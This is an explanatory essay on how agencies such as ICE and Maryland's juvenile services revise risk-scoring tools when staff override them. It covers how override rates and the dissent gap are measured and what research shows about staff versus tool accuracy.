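# How agencies revise scoring tools when staff disagree with them, and what follows

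## Scoring tools, the staff who apply them and the officials who edit them

A scoring tool is a set of rules or a statistical model that turns facts about a case into a score and, usually, a recommendation. Public agencies use these tools when deciding whom to detain before a hearing, which families to investigate, how closely to supervise someone on probation and whom to admit to a service. The recommendation is rarely binding. A staff member makes the decision and can depart from the tool, but in many agencies must record the reason for doing so.

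Agencies also revise their tools, sometimes because staff keep disagreeing with the results. Officials may drop a question, change the weight of an answer or change the recommendation for a given score. Revisions made for this reason bring the tool closer to what staff already do. They may fix a fault that staff had noticed or turn a staff prejudice into a rule. The best-documented case is at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). *The Human Factor*, an article on the agency's detention tool, reports that officers' dissent contributed to harsher scoring rules.

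### The parts of a tool

*Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (DRAI) Validation Study* (Schlossman, Betsinger and Altekruse, 2025) describes Maryland's tool for juvenile detention, which has all the usual parts. When police arrest a young person and ask for detention, an intake officer of the state's Department of Juvenile Services answers six *items*, which are questions of fact about the case. Each answer carries *points*, which add up to a score between −1 and 11. Two *cut-offs*, the scores at which the risk level changes, divide that range into three *risk levels*: low (up to 1), moderate (2 to 4) and high (5 or more). A *recommendation matrix* then combines the risk level with the kind of offence alleged to give a default decision, and a person makes the final decision after that. The default may be release, secure detention, or "community detention", which means supervision outside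 a locked facility, with or without electronic monitoring.

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 15-year-old boy for stealing a car. He has no other charges pending. Last year he spent some weeks on electronic monitoring as an alternative to detention, and in the spring he missed a court hearing.

| Item | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 15 | 0 |
| Most serious current charge is car theft | Yes | 2 |
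| Current and pending charges in Category III, a middle band of offences | One at most | 0 |
| Misdemeanours in the last three months | None | 0 |
| Alternative to detention in the last two years | Yes | 2 |
| Missed hearing, warrant or escape in the past year | Yes | 1 |
| **Total** | | **5** |

His five points are just enough to place him in the high-risk level. Because his charge involves neither violence nor a gun, the matrix assigns him community detention. But an aunt has told the officer she will take the boy in and bring him to court. The department's list of mitigating factors includes an adult willing to supervise, so the officer ticks that reason and releases him, though a supervisor may have to approve the release.

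The Maryland Department of Juvenile Services' *Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (DRAI)* form has separate lines for the score, the risk level, the matrix's recommendation and the actual decision. For this boy the last two lines differ, which makes the decision an *override*, a final decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. *Dissent* is a wider term for any recorded disagreement with the tool by the staff who apply it, including an objection that a supervisor rejects.

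Administrators who see many overrides like this one and want fewer could raise the upper cut-off from 5 to 6, remove the point for missed hearings, or change one cell of the matrix. After any of these edits, the tool would recommend release for this boy and the officer would agree, so the case would no longer count as an override even though the decision is the same. The edits differ in which other youths they affect. Changing the cell affects only high-risk youths whose charges involve no violence and no firearm, while raising the cut-off affects every youth with exactly 5 points. Some of those youths are charged with violent crimes, and their default would drop from secure detention to electronic monitoring.

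Most juvenile detention tools list cases that require detention whatever the score. Maryland, for example, requires secure detention for its most serious category of offences. Steinhart (2006) wrote *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment*, a practice guide for the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a US charity that has promoted detention reform since the 1990s. In it, Steinhart warned designers to keep the list short, because each entry detains children regardless of their underlying risk.

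### Points set by hand and points fitted to outcomes

The points can come from a committee or from data. Steinhart's guide describes the committee method, which he calls consensus design. Judges, probation staff, police, prosecutors and defence lawyers borrow risk factors that research elsewhere has tied to reoffending, and settle the points by discussion, "informed guesswork" and estimates of how many young people would be detained under each option. Of the sites in the foundation's programme, only New York City had used a statistical method.

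Steinhart reprints an example from Santa Clara County, California. Possession of a firearm earns 10 points, a violent felony against a person 7, and most misdemeanours 3. A total of 10 or more means detention, so the score for a firearm amounts to a policy of detaining any child accused of possessing one, unless mitigating factors lower the total. A committee can also choose points that don't suit its cut-off. Steinhart describes one that set its cut-off for detention at 8 and then gave 8 points to every type of felony, so its draft would have recommended detaining any child whose alleged offence was more serious than a misdemeanour.

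The points in a fitted tool are based on the outcomes of past cases. For Maryland's current version, Schlossman and colleagues followed 603 young people assessed between July 2021 and June 2023 until the hearing on their charges. They tested about 250 possible predictors against three outcomes: a new arrest, a new arrest for a violent crime, and a failure to appear in court. They used Cox regression, which models how soon an event happens while a person is at liberty. It gives each predictor a hazard ratio, the factor by which that predictor multiplies the rate of the event. Recent misdemeanours had a hazard ratio of 1.62 for new arrests, which the researchers rounded up to 2 points.

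A procedure like this still involves plenty of judgement. The researchers kept only items that were predictive both in Baltimore City and in the rest of the state, because they wanted the tool to work fairly across regions and groups. They gave the item on Category III offences 3 points, although its measured effect supported 2, because the tool then separated moderate from high risk more cleanly. They set the cut-offs based on where reoffending rates climbed, while making sure that each risk level held a useful number of youths.

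Even when a score is fitted to data, people still have to decide what it recommends. US judges who set conditions of release before trial can consult the Public Safety Assessment, a fitted tool with nine factors. In Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the scoring sheet, two or more missed hearings in the past two years add 4 points to the total for failure to appear and a pending charge adds 1, because missed hearings have the stronger statistical relationship with the outcome. The totals are converted to scores from 1 to 6, but the statistics do not determine the level of supervision. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves a local team to choose the level for each box of the matrix. The team chooses before it knows how people with a given score behave in its own courts, and under the guide it should adjust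 the matrix once it has local results. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, for example, combines two of the scores into five risk levels and moves a defendant up one level if the tool has flagged a risk of violence. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Department of Justice, says a pretrial matrix should be a "stakeholder consensus product".

Both kinds of tool are therefore open to revision. Officials can agree to change hand-set points, and fitted points may need changing when the pattern in the past cases they were derived from no longer holds. *Validation*, a test of whether scores predict the outcome they are meant to predict, shows whether the pattern still holds. The previous version of Maryland's tool, in use since 2017, had almost stopped sorting young people by risk of arrest. Among the 603 young people, 18 per cent of its low-risk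 group had a new arrest, compared with 22 per cent of the moderate-risk group and 21 per cent of the high-risk group. Its area under the curve for new arrests was 0.573, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The new version reached 0.668, but Schlossman and colleagues measured it on the same young people from whom they had derived the points, which overstates a new tool's accuracy.

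### Officer, supervisor, administrator

The *front-line officer* meets the person, hears the police account and perhaps telephones the parents. Officers cannot change how many points an answer carries, but they choose the answers, and some items leave room for judgement. On the Santa Clara form, an officer may add a point if the alleged behaviour was "particularly severe or violent" and subtract one if the youth's part in it was remote. Such additions can reach 3 points, and so can deductions. The middle band runs only from 7 to 9, so an officer can often move a case across a cut-off without recording an override. Steinhart recommended written guidelines for such items and a check on how staff use them.

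The *supervisor* reviews the form and the officer's reasons, often without meeting the person. In Santa Clara, an override needs the supervisor's signature. Koulish reports in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* that the supervisor at ICE makes the final decision and never meets the detainee. A supervisor can change the outcome of a case but not the rule that produced the recommendation.

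The *administrator* is responsible for the rules: the items, points, cut-offs and matrix, and the list of reasons that staff may give for an override. In practice several people share the role. Maryland's department rewrote its tool with a group of its own leaders, consultants from the Casey Foundation and university researchers. Administrators see totals and rates across thousands of cases, but they know only what staff wrote down about an individual case, which can be very little. In 193 of the 258 overrides that Schlossman and colleagues examined, the officer had picked "Other" as the reason and either left the text blank or written something uninformative.

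The classic account of why officers and supervisors have this freedom is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980). He wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with citizens face to face and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. He argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", and he thought society unprepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". A format can miss, to use Steinhart's example, that the warrant on which a youth was brought in was a mistake. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) adds that a caseworker can respond to a new kind of case on the day it arrives, while an algorithm can adapt only through later data. But Lipsky also saw that large caseloads push workers into treating people in bulk, and that at worst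 they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Agencies wanted scoring tools in large part because of these problems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) uses Lipsky to describe the same tension between consistent rules and attention to the individual case.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reviews evidence from Virginia that judges' discretion in using a risk tool at sentencing both harmed and helped defendants. Judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. They also systematically departed from recommendations that would have lengthened the sentences of young people, sparing them some of the tool's harm.

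*Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* argues that Lipsky leaves out the discretion of senior managers, who can themselves add to the muddled policies and short resources that front-line staff struggle with. This matters for scoring tools because an administrator who moves a cut-off exercises discretion over everyone who later receives an affected score, while an officer who overrides a score does so for only one person.

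### The revision cycle

A *revision* is a change administrators make to any part of the tool or to its override rules, and a *version* is the tool as it stands between two revisions. Dissent can prompt a revision when staff disagree with the tool's recommendations often enough for someone to notice. Administrators then diagnose the cause and edit the tool. Staff make new decisions after seeing the new version's recommendations, and administrators use data from those decisions when they next judge the tool. If the tool's own output has shaped those data, the process is a feedback loop.

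Different problems can produce the same number of overrides, so the right response depends on the cause. Steinhart lists several causes he encountered in juvenile detention. The form may omit an offence that staff take seriously, so they override the score whenever a child is charged with it. Parents may refuse to collect a child whose score allows release. A middle score may call for home confinement in a county that has no such programme, so staff put the child in a cell. Or staff may simply prefer their own judgement to the tool. In his checklist for high override rates, Steinhart advises adjusting the points only for the omitted offence. The other problems call for better contact with parents, a new programme, or training and supervision. An administrator who changes the points to solve one of them alters the measurement of risk for a reason unrelated to risk.

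Many revisions start for reasons other than staff disagreement, such as a new law, a change of policy or a failed validation. In 2000, for example, a California ballot initiative required the detention of minors charged with certain offences, and counties had to change their forms. The reason for a revision matters when studying how dissent affects a tool, because a tool made harsher after a year of overrides may have been changed for unrelated reasons.

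In Maryland, the causes of each revision are hard to separate. In 2006, after a validation study and advice from the Casey Foundation's programme, the department replaced its statewide tool with six local ones. Under pressure from local stakeholders, each tool also gained a list of override reasons that made detention mandatory. According to Schlossman and colleagues, these lists reflected regional attitudes about which acts deserved detention rather than predictions of risk. They remained part of the tools until 2013. The 2025 version followed a weak validation that state law had required, but the work also came after a sharp rise in carjackings and car thefts had brought detention decisions under scrutiny.

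The effects of the July 2021 edit are the hardest to separate. The department raised both cut-offs by one point, based on an analysis that predicted a negligible effect on public safety. In the same update, it ended mandatory detention for the second most serious category of offences and allowed staff to release youths charged with possessing a firearm if a supervisor approved. The changes came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the department was already trying to empty its facilities to slow the virus. If overrides fell that autumn, it would be impossible to tell from the override rate alone which of these changes was responsible.

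## How staff disagreement is recorded and measured

To count overrides, an agency needs only the tool's recommendation and the final decision, but ICE also records whether its officers agree with the tool. The tool, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), rates each migrant in custody as low, medium or high on two scales, risk of flight and risk to public safety. Each pair of ratings leads to one of four outputs: release, detention with the option of a bond (a payment that secures release), detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine". According to *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), the officer then marks whether he or she agrees with the tool and gives reasons for any disagreement, and the case goes to the supervisor for the final decision.

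An override can therefore occur even when the officer agreed with the tool. "Supervisor to determine" is a referral without a recommendation, so it cannot be overridden. Evans and Koulish point out that it also means the supervisor does not have to justify a departure from the tool.

### The override rate and its denominator

The usual summary figure is

override rate = overrides ÷ cases in which the tool made a recommendation

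Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people and recommends detention for 500 and release for 500. Supervisors override 5 of the detention recommendations and 200 of the release recommendations. The overall override rate is 205 in 1,000, or 20.5 per cent.

Administrators then change the tool so that it refers 300 of the release cases to a supervisor without a recommendation. Supervisors had overridden 180 of these 300, and they decide every case as before. The tool now makes 700 recommendations, and supervisors override 25 of them, in the same 5 detention cases and the same 20 release cases. The override rate falls to 3.6 per cent, although 695 people are detained under both versions.

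Dividing the 25 overrides by all 1,000 assessments instead gives a rate of 2.5 per cent. Among release recommendations alone, the rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent, and among detention recommendations it stays at 1 per cent. An agency that reports only "the override rate" could mean any of these rates.

Referral is one of four ways an override rate can fall. For each one, the table starts from the original 205 overrides in 1,000 cases.

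| What changes | Example | New rate | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool moves to the staff | It recommends detention for the 300 contested cases, and supervisors decide as before | 14.5% | None |
| The staff move to the tool | Supervisors accept half of the release recommendations they used to override | 10.5% | 100 more releases |
| The tool stops recommending | It refers the 300 contested cases | 3.6% | None |
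| The mix of cases changes | 800 people now get a detention recommendation and 200 a release recommendation, with the same override rate for each kind | 8.8% | None for any given kind of case |

Referral lowers the override rate most because it removes the contested cases from both the count of overrides and the total number of cases. Changing the recommendation to detention in the same 300 cases turns 180 overrides into agreements, but it also turns 120 agreements into overrides, because supervisors had been releasing those people. An administrator who wanted a low override rate would do best to refer the cases on which staff disagree most with the tool.

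According to Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, ICE judged its scoring tool by how often supervisors overrode it. Their records from 2012 to 2016 do not show growth in referrals, the cases the tool left to supervisors. Referrals made up 22.8, 22.1 and 22.3 per cent of cases in the three periods they compare. They also use the scoring rules to derive a count of 86,526 referrals for the third period, more than half of all cases, but they seem to have swapped two boxes of the scoring matrix. With the boxes as printed, the count is 50,563, or 32 per cent, before excluding some cases in which the law requires detention. The override rate could still have been affected, because ICE changed which combinations of risk it referred. If ICE starts referring a combination that supervisors often overrode and stops referring one they rarely overrode, the override rate falls while the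 share of referrals stays the same.

### Direction

In the example, supervisors overrode 40 per cent of release recommendations and 1 per cent of detention recommendations. Another agency could have the same total override rate of 20.5 per cent with equal rates in both directions, which would give no sign that its staff wanted more detention overall. An administrator who sees only the total cannot tell whether a revision meant to satisfy staff should make the tool harsher, more lenient or better at sorting cases.

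Koulish and Evans report that in 2017 ICE's override rate for people at low risk to public safety rose from about 15 per cent in February to almost 40 per cent in May, as supervisors detained people whom the tool would have released. The rate dropped in June, when ICE stopped the tool from recommending release for anyone. This is the case in the first row of the table, where the tool is changed to match staff decisions more closely.

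The opposite kind of override is much rarer. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people for whom the RCA had recommended detention, or about 3 per cent, according to *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, an HSToday news report on an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The years and denominators differ too much for an exact comparison with 2017, but an audit that looked only at releases would have missed every override of the 2017 kind.

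### Disagreement that never enters the count

Like officers in Santa Clara, ICE officers can influence a recommendation through the answers they enter. The RCA takes much of its information from databases, but officers must ask about and record "special vulnerabilities", which include serious illness, pregnancy, being a child's main carer and having suffered persecution. In its first years, the tool recommended release or made a referral for anyone with a recorded vulnerability, unless the rules on mandatory detention applied. Koulish and Evans found a vulnerability on record in only 6 per cent of 454,891 cases. They consider this implausibly low, because in a random sample 37 per cent of people came from El Salvador, Guatemala or Honduras, countries from which many flee violence, and 17 per cent were women. If an officer leaves the box empty, the tool may recommend detention, the supervisor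 may agree, and the file will show no disagreement. The demographic data make under-recording likely, but they don't establish whether officers omitted vulnerabilities deliberately or missed them in hurried interviews.

Silent compliance has the opposite effect on the outcome, and records don't show it either. An officer who follows a recommendation they think is wrong leaves the same record as one who thinks it is right. When staff have to explain only their disagreements, following the recommendation is also less work, so a fall in the rate of recorded disagreement may mean that staff have become busier or more resigned.

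Requiring staff to explain an override will deter few overrides if they can satisfy the form with a few empty words. The inspector general's auditors examined 266 of the releases that went against the RCA, and HSToday reports that 190 of them, or 71 per cent, lacked a sufficient justification.

### The dissent gap

In *The Human Factor*, Robert Koulish and Ernesto Calvo of the University of Maryland measure the direction of disagreement at ICE by the *dissent gap*, the dissent rate in cases scored low risk minus the rate in cases scored high risk. A positive gap means that staff object more often when the tool scores someone as low risk. "Risk" here means risk to public safety, and "dissent" mostly means a supervisor's override.

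*The Human Factor* draws on 1.4 million RCA records from 2012 to 2016, which ICE released under the Freedom of Information Act. Many of these records are not detention decisions. In a file of the same size covering the same years, Koulish and Evans counted 744,474 detain-or-release records; most of the others assigned a security level to people already in detention. After they removed incomplete, duplicate and invalid entries, 454,891 remained. The main comparison in *The Human Factor* covers only two of the tool's 19 versions, 2.3 and 6.3, which were in use around the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections, and excludes everyone at medium risk. It includes 124,303 cases under version 2.3 and 99,422 under version 6.3.

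A raw gap could arise because low-risk and high-risk cases differ in other ways that affect dissent. Koulish and Calvo therefore use the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method that economists developed to study pay gaps. It fits one regression to each group, which estimates how strongly each recorded factor goes with dissent in that group. It then splits the gap into two parts:

gap = (x_L − x_H) × b_H + (b_L − b_H) × x_L

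Here x_L and x_H are the average values of the factors in the low-risk and high-risk groups, and b_L and b_H are the estimated effects of those factors, including each group's baseline. The first term is the *explained* part, which comes from the groups having different characteristics. The second is the *unexplained* part, which comes from staff responding differently to the same characteristics.

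In a made-up example, the only factor is a high flight rating, which 60 per cent of the low-risk group and 20 per cent of the high-risk group have. In the high-risk group, staff dissent in 15 per cent of cases with that rating and 5 per cent of cases without it, for an overall rate of 7 per cent. In the low-risk group the figures are 30 and 10 per cent, for an overall rate of 22 per cent, which is 15 points higher. If high flight ratings were as common in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group, dissent there would rise from 7 to 11 per cent. The difference in how common the rating is therefore explains 4 of the 15 points, leaving 11 unexplained.

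Koulish and Calvo use as factors the number of days to the election, the person's flight rating, the office's total caseload, and its high-risk and low-risk caseloads on each scale. They also allow for fixed differences between offices. The results in the 2019 working paper are as follows.

| | Version 2.3 | Version 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent in low-risk cases | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Dissent in high-risk cases | 17.8% | 1.7% |
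| Dissent gap | 14.9 points | 18.6 points |
| Explained part | 10.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Unexplained part | 4.7 points | 9.9 points |

Dissent fell from one version to the other by 12 points in low-risk cases and 16 points in high-risk cases. A figure caption in the same paper mistakenly gives these falls as the gaps within each version.

The gap widened even though staff dissented less at both levels of risk, because dissent in high-risk cases almost disappeared. The paper's pooled figures imply that dissent across low-risk and high-risk cases together fell from about 28 to about 8 per cent, while the low-risk share of those cases fell from roughly 70 per cent to a third. At version 2.3's dissent rates, that change in mix alone would have lowered overall dissent to about 23 per cent, a quarter of the actual fall. Some of the change in mix came from ICE's own edits, which gave many people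 higher public-safety ratings.

The gap may have widened partly because version 6.3 gave staff the harsher recommendation they wanted in high-risk cases, where dissent nearly disappeared. In the matrix that Koulish and Evans reconstruct, the harshest recommendation that risk ratings alone could produce under version 2.3 was detention with bond. A supervisor who refused bond to a high-risk person was therefore being harsher than the tool recommended. If the records count this as dissent, part of the 17.8 per cent came from staff who found the tool too lenient even in high-risk cases. Version 6.3 recommended detention without bond for everyone at high risk to public safety, so staff could dissent in those cases only by being more lenient.

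The low-risk figure is a share of all cases at low risk to public safety, including those in which the tool made no recommendation to override. In Koulish and Evans's third period, about three-quarters of low-risk cases fell into boxes where the matrix leaves the decision to the supervisor unless the law requires detention. Dissent from the release recommendations that the tool did make was therefore probably well above 20 per cent.

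The 2021 published version of *The Human Factor* concludes in its abstract that larger gaps led to harsher scoring updates in later versions. Its evidence for this claim is historical and qualitative. The working paper groups the 19 versions into three periods separated by two substantial rewrites, and two rewrites are too few to test statistically whether larger gaps lead to harsher updates.

### Dissent under unchanged rules

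The scoring rules stay fixed within a single version, so any change in dissent must come from the staff, the cases or the way people use the tool. *The Human Factor* found large changes within versions. Under version 2.3, dissent fell from 30 per cent to a little over 15 per cent in the year after the 2012 election. Under version 6.3, it rose from about 4 per cent to almost 14 per cent as the 2016 election approached. An agency that revised its tool in early 2013 and compared the rates before and after would have credited the revision with a decline that was already under way.

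Koulish and Calvo suggest that the first change in the rate reflects staff getting used to a new tool. The timing supports this explanation, because Evans and Koulish report that ICE extended the RCA from its pilot offices to the whole country between November 2012 and the end of January 2013. But new offices were therefore joining the data around the time of the election, which could have changed the rate even if no supervisor behaved differently.

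Familiarity cannot account for the rise in 2016. In the decomposition, the approach of each election is associated with a wider gap, even after allowing for the recorded factors. The 2016 estimate is fragile because the offices' caseloads grew over the same months. Total caseload and days to the election have a correlation of −0.85, so the regression cannot easily separate a political effect from the effect of a busier office. Some of the other factors are even harder to separate. Under version 2.3, an office's load of high-flight-risk cases and its load of low-security-risk cases have a correlation of 0.998. The first contributes an estimated −33 points to the explained part of the gap and the second +45 points, when the overall gap is 15 points. The totals are usable, but the estimates for individual factors are not very reliable.

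Koulish and Calvo also examine dissent around a single event, the ICE officers' union's endorsement of Donald Trump for president on Monday 26 September 2016. Over the 44 days around the endorsement, staff dissented in 1,319 of 5,060 low-risk cases, or 26 per cent. The rate was 43.5 per cent on the Tuesday after it and 53.1 per cent on the Wednesday. The rules had not changed, and a sudden influx of unusual cases on those two days seems unlikely. However, there were only about 115 low-risk cases a day on average, and one supervisor may have decided many of them. The accompanying decomposition also puts low-risk dissent over the same period at 7.4 per cent, which is inconsistent with the 26 per cent figure. The spike is good evidence that staff can use dissent to express a political view, as Koulish and Calvo argue, but its size is uncertain.

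### Whether the unexplained part is bias

Koulish and Calvo call the unexplained part of the gap "punitive bias" and sometimes "punitive intent". In their model, the term means the difference between the low-risk and high-risk groups in how the recorded factors relate to dissent. An ordinary reader will take it to mean that officers are prejudiced in favour of punishment, which is a much larger claim.

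The unexplained part also includes the effect of every difference between cases that the model leaves out. The listed factors do not include the person's offences, family ties or vulnerabilities, or whether the law required detention, though the supervisor can see much of this information. If low-risk files more often contain a troubling detail that the score omits, staff will dissent more often in those cases, and the decomposition will count the extra dissent as bias. Adding the missing facts could shrink or enlarge the unexplained part.

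Its size also depends on a choice of method. In the made-up case above, the explained part came from giving the high-risk group the low-risk group's share of high flight ratings. Giving the low-risk group the high-risk group's share instead would lower its dissent from 22 to 14 per cent, so 8 points would be explained and only 7 would not. Both methods are valid and use the same data. The working paper's rise from 4.7 to 9.9 unexplained points rests on one of these choices, and the paper cautions that the samples behind the two figures are not directly comparable.

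The evidence is strong for the weaker claim that ICE staff were harsher than their tool. Supervisors repeatedly detained people whom the tool would have released, most visibly in early 2017, and seldom did the reverse. The unexplained part of the gap does not show why. Koulish and Calvo themselves mention a motive other than prejudice, which is that an agency may punish staff more severely for releasing the wrong person than for detaining a harmless one. A supervisor who detains a low-risk person for fear of blame adds as much to "punitive bias" as one who does it out of hostility to migrants.

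## Whether disagreement shows that the tool is wrong

An administrator can reasonably argue that frequent overrides are grounds for rewriting the tool. Staff meet the person and read the file, so they know facts that the tool lacks. If they keep rejecting its recommendations in the same kind of case, the tool is probably wrong about those cases. A tool also has no effect when staff ignore it, so a less accurate score that they follow may be more useful.

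Each step of this argument can fail. Staff may have information that the tool lacks and still predict less accurately. A pattern of overrides can come from a shared habit rather than a flaw in the tool. And if administrators rewrite the tool to recommend what staff would have done anyway, it has no more influence than a tool that staff ignore.

### Where disagreement comes from

Overrides have at least five common sources, which leave different traces in detailed records.

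| Source of dissent | What the records would show | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Staff keep naming the same specific fact | People with that fact have different outcomes from others with the same score |
| Legal or coding error | Overrides cluster on one answer, one rule or one period | Recalculating the score from the original files, or checking the rule against the law, gives a different result |
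| Local custom | Offices with similar cases have different override rates | Staff who transfer adopt the habits of the new office |
| Fear of blame | Overrides lean towards caution and rise after a publicised failure | They fall when someone else shares the responsibility |
| Political preference | The rate moves with political events while the rules and cases stay the same | It also moves among staff whose own jobs are not at stake |

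Some of the best evidence on fear of blame comes from bail courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Scrutiny made these judges override the tool less often, which an agency could easily have mistaken for growing confidence in it.

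A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One explanation Albright offers is that the recommendation reduces the judge's liability if the decision turns out badly.

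Political preference is harder to separate from fear because elections can provoke both. The sudden rise in dissent at ICE after the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump seems to reflect preference more than fear, since no supervisor there was running for office.

### Why harsh overrides escape checking

Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 people, and staff release 70 of them and detain 30. Police later arrest 7 of the 70 for a new offence. Nobody can observe how many of the other 30 would have offended if released, and the agency's records would be the same whether none or all of them would have.

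Suppose the tool recommends detention for 100 people and staff release 30 of them. If 6 of the 30 are arrested again, the agency can compare that 20 per cent with the rate it expected for people with those scores. It cannot make the same check when staff detain people the tool recommended releasing, because it cannot observe what they would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects the data used to retrain a tool.

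Nearly all the mistakes an agency can see are mistakes of leniency, because a crime by a released person leads to a police report, while there is no record of the mistake when staff detain someone who would have stayed out of trouble. An administrator who learns only from visible mistakes will make the tool harsher even if staff are wrong equally often in both directions.

### Whether staff see what the tool misses

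A computer fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether staff notice when a score is wrong. Since August 2016, hotline workers deciding whether to investigate a call had seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from the family's records. It reflected the risk that the child would later enter care or be the subject of another call. If the risk of entering care scored 18 or more, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without one. But the database sometimes returned zeros for facts about the family, so some of the scores workers saw were too low and others too high.

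In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff investigated 66 per cent of the calls marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. When social workers visited families in this band, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low and for 15 per cent of the others.

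Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except in the top band. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of errors in Maryland's sentencing recommendations that showed the opposite pattern. Judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but went along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

The hotline workers were well placed to catch these errors because they had heard the call, could look up the family's correct history in the database, and had learned to do the job without a score. The study also uses the tool's own corrected score as its main benchmark. It shows that staff could recover information the computer had lost, which is easier than improving on a tool that works properly.

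The overrides at the hotline contained evidence of a real fault, but no one could tell from them what the fault was. An administrator who responded by raising the threshold of 18 would have removed the flag from correctly scored families and left the zeros in the database.

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city had less information, and generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. The report gave the tool's scores and recommendation, along with details the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address and any concerns of the pretrial services officer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

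A judge might override the tool because she ranks defendants differently, or because she accepts its ranking but wants to release more or fewer people. To tell these apart, Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed. For a judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants, they estimate how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the tool had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. If the judge differs from the tool only in her cut-off, the defendants she releases would miss court or be arrested again at the same rate as the tool's. A higher rate means she is worse than the tool at identifying risky defendants.

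The judges detained some people the tool would have released, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They could do this because the court's rota assigned judges almost at random among cases from the same shift and period, so the judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly all of theirs, and those cases showed how nearly all defendants behaved when released. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for a range of score thresholds. Without the comparison between judges, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

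An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. On average, their decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the same release rate. About 69 per cent would have done better by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the tool.

Some of these results depend heavily on where the line ends up. Its estimate of misconduct if the court had released everyone is 14.7 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent among the 83 per cent who were actually released. These figures imply a rate of only about 9 per cent for the people whom judges detained, which would be lower than the rate for those they released. But an error of one point in the 14.7 would move that figure by about six points. The finding that most judges do worse than the tool is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and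 made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about everyone else, 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, so an administrator could not have identified them from override rates. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Changing the tool to match the typical override in this court would have made it worse, though learning from the best judges might have improved it.

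### Whether repeated overrides point to a fault

US federal probation officers use a 15-item tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to set how closely they supervise people. They can override the level it assigns if a supervisor approves. People at every level are at liberty, so the agency can see new arrests whether or not the officer followed the tool. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) tracked 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment. Officers overrode the tool for 10.6 per cent of them, almost always to raise the level.

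About 45 per cent of these overrides came under a policy that allowed officers to raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offence. Officers moved 93 per cent of this group to the highest level. The original levels had sorted these people fairly well, although such repeated overrides might suggest a fault in the tool. Of those rated low risk, 6.5 per cent were arrested again, compared with 16.2 per cent at low/moderate and 25 per cent at moderate risk. After the overrides, the area under the curve fell from 0.66 to 0.51, barely better than chance, because nearly everyone was at the same level.

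The study counted arrests for any offence, but officers may have been worried mainly about another sex offence. The arrest data do not show how well the tool predicts that narrower outcome.

Officers made most of the other overrides at their own discretion, and these reduced the area under the curve by less, from 0.67 to 0.63. More than half of the reasons they gave concerned factors that the tool already measures, such as drug use and criminal history. These officers thought the tool gave these factors too little weight, so their overrides counted them twice. Some officers cited electronic monitoring, which gives them more work but is not evidence that the person is more dangerous. The area under the curve also fell in a Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues review, even though officers there lowered more risk levels than they raised.

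A fall in predictive accuracy does not prove that the officers were wrong, however. If they correctly identified the most dangerous people, and close supervision then kept those people out of trouble, the low arrest rate would make the officers' judgement look poor. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overridden group had a total arrest rate of 15 per cent under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both totals cover the same people and the same arrests, so they would match whatever effect supervision had.

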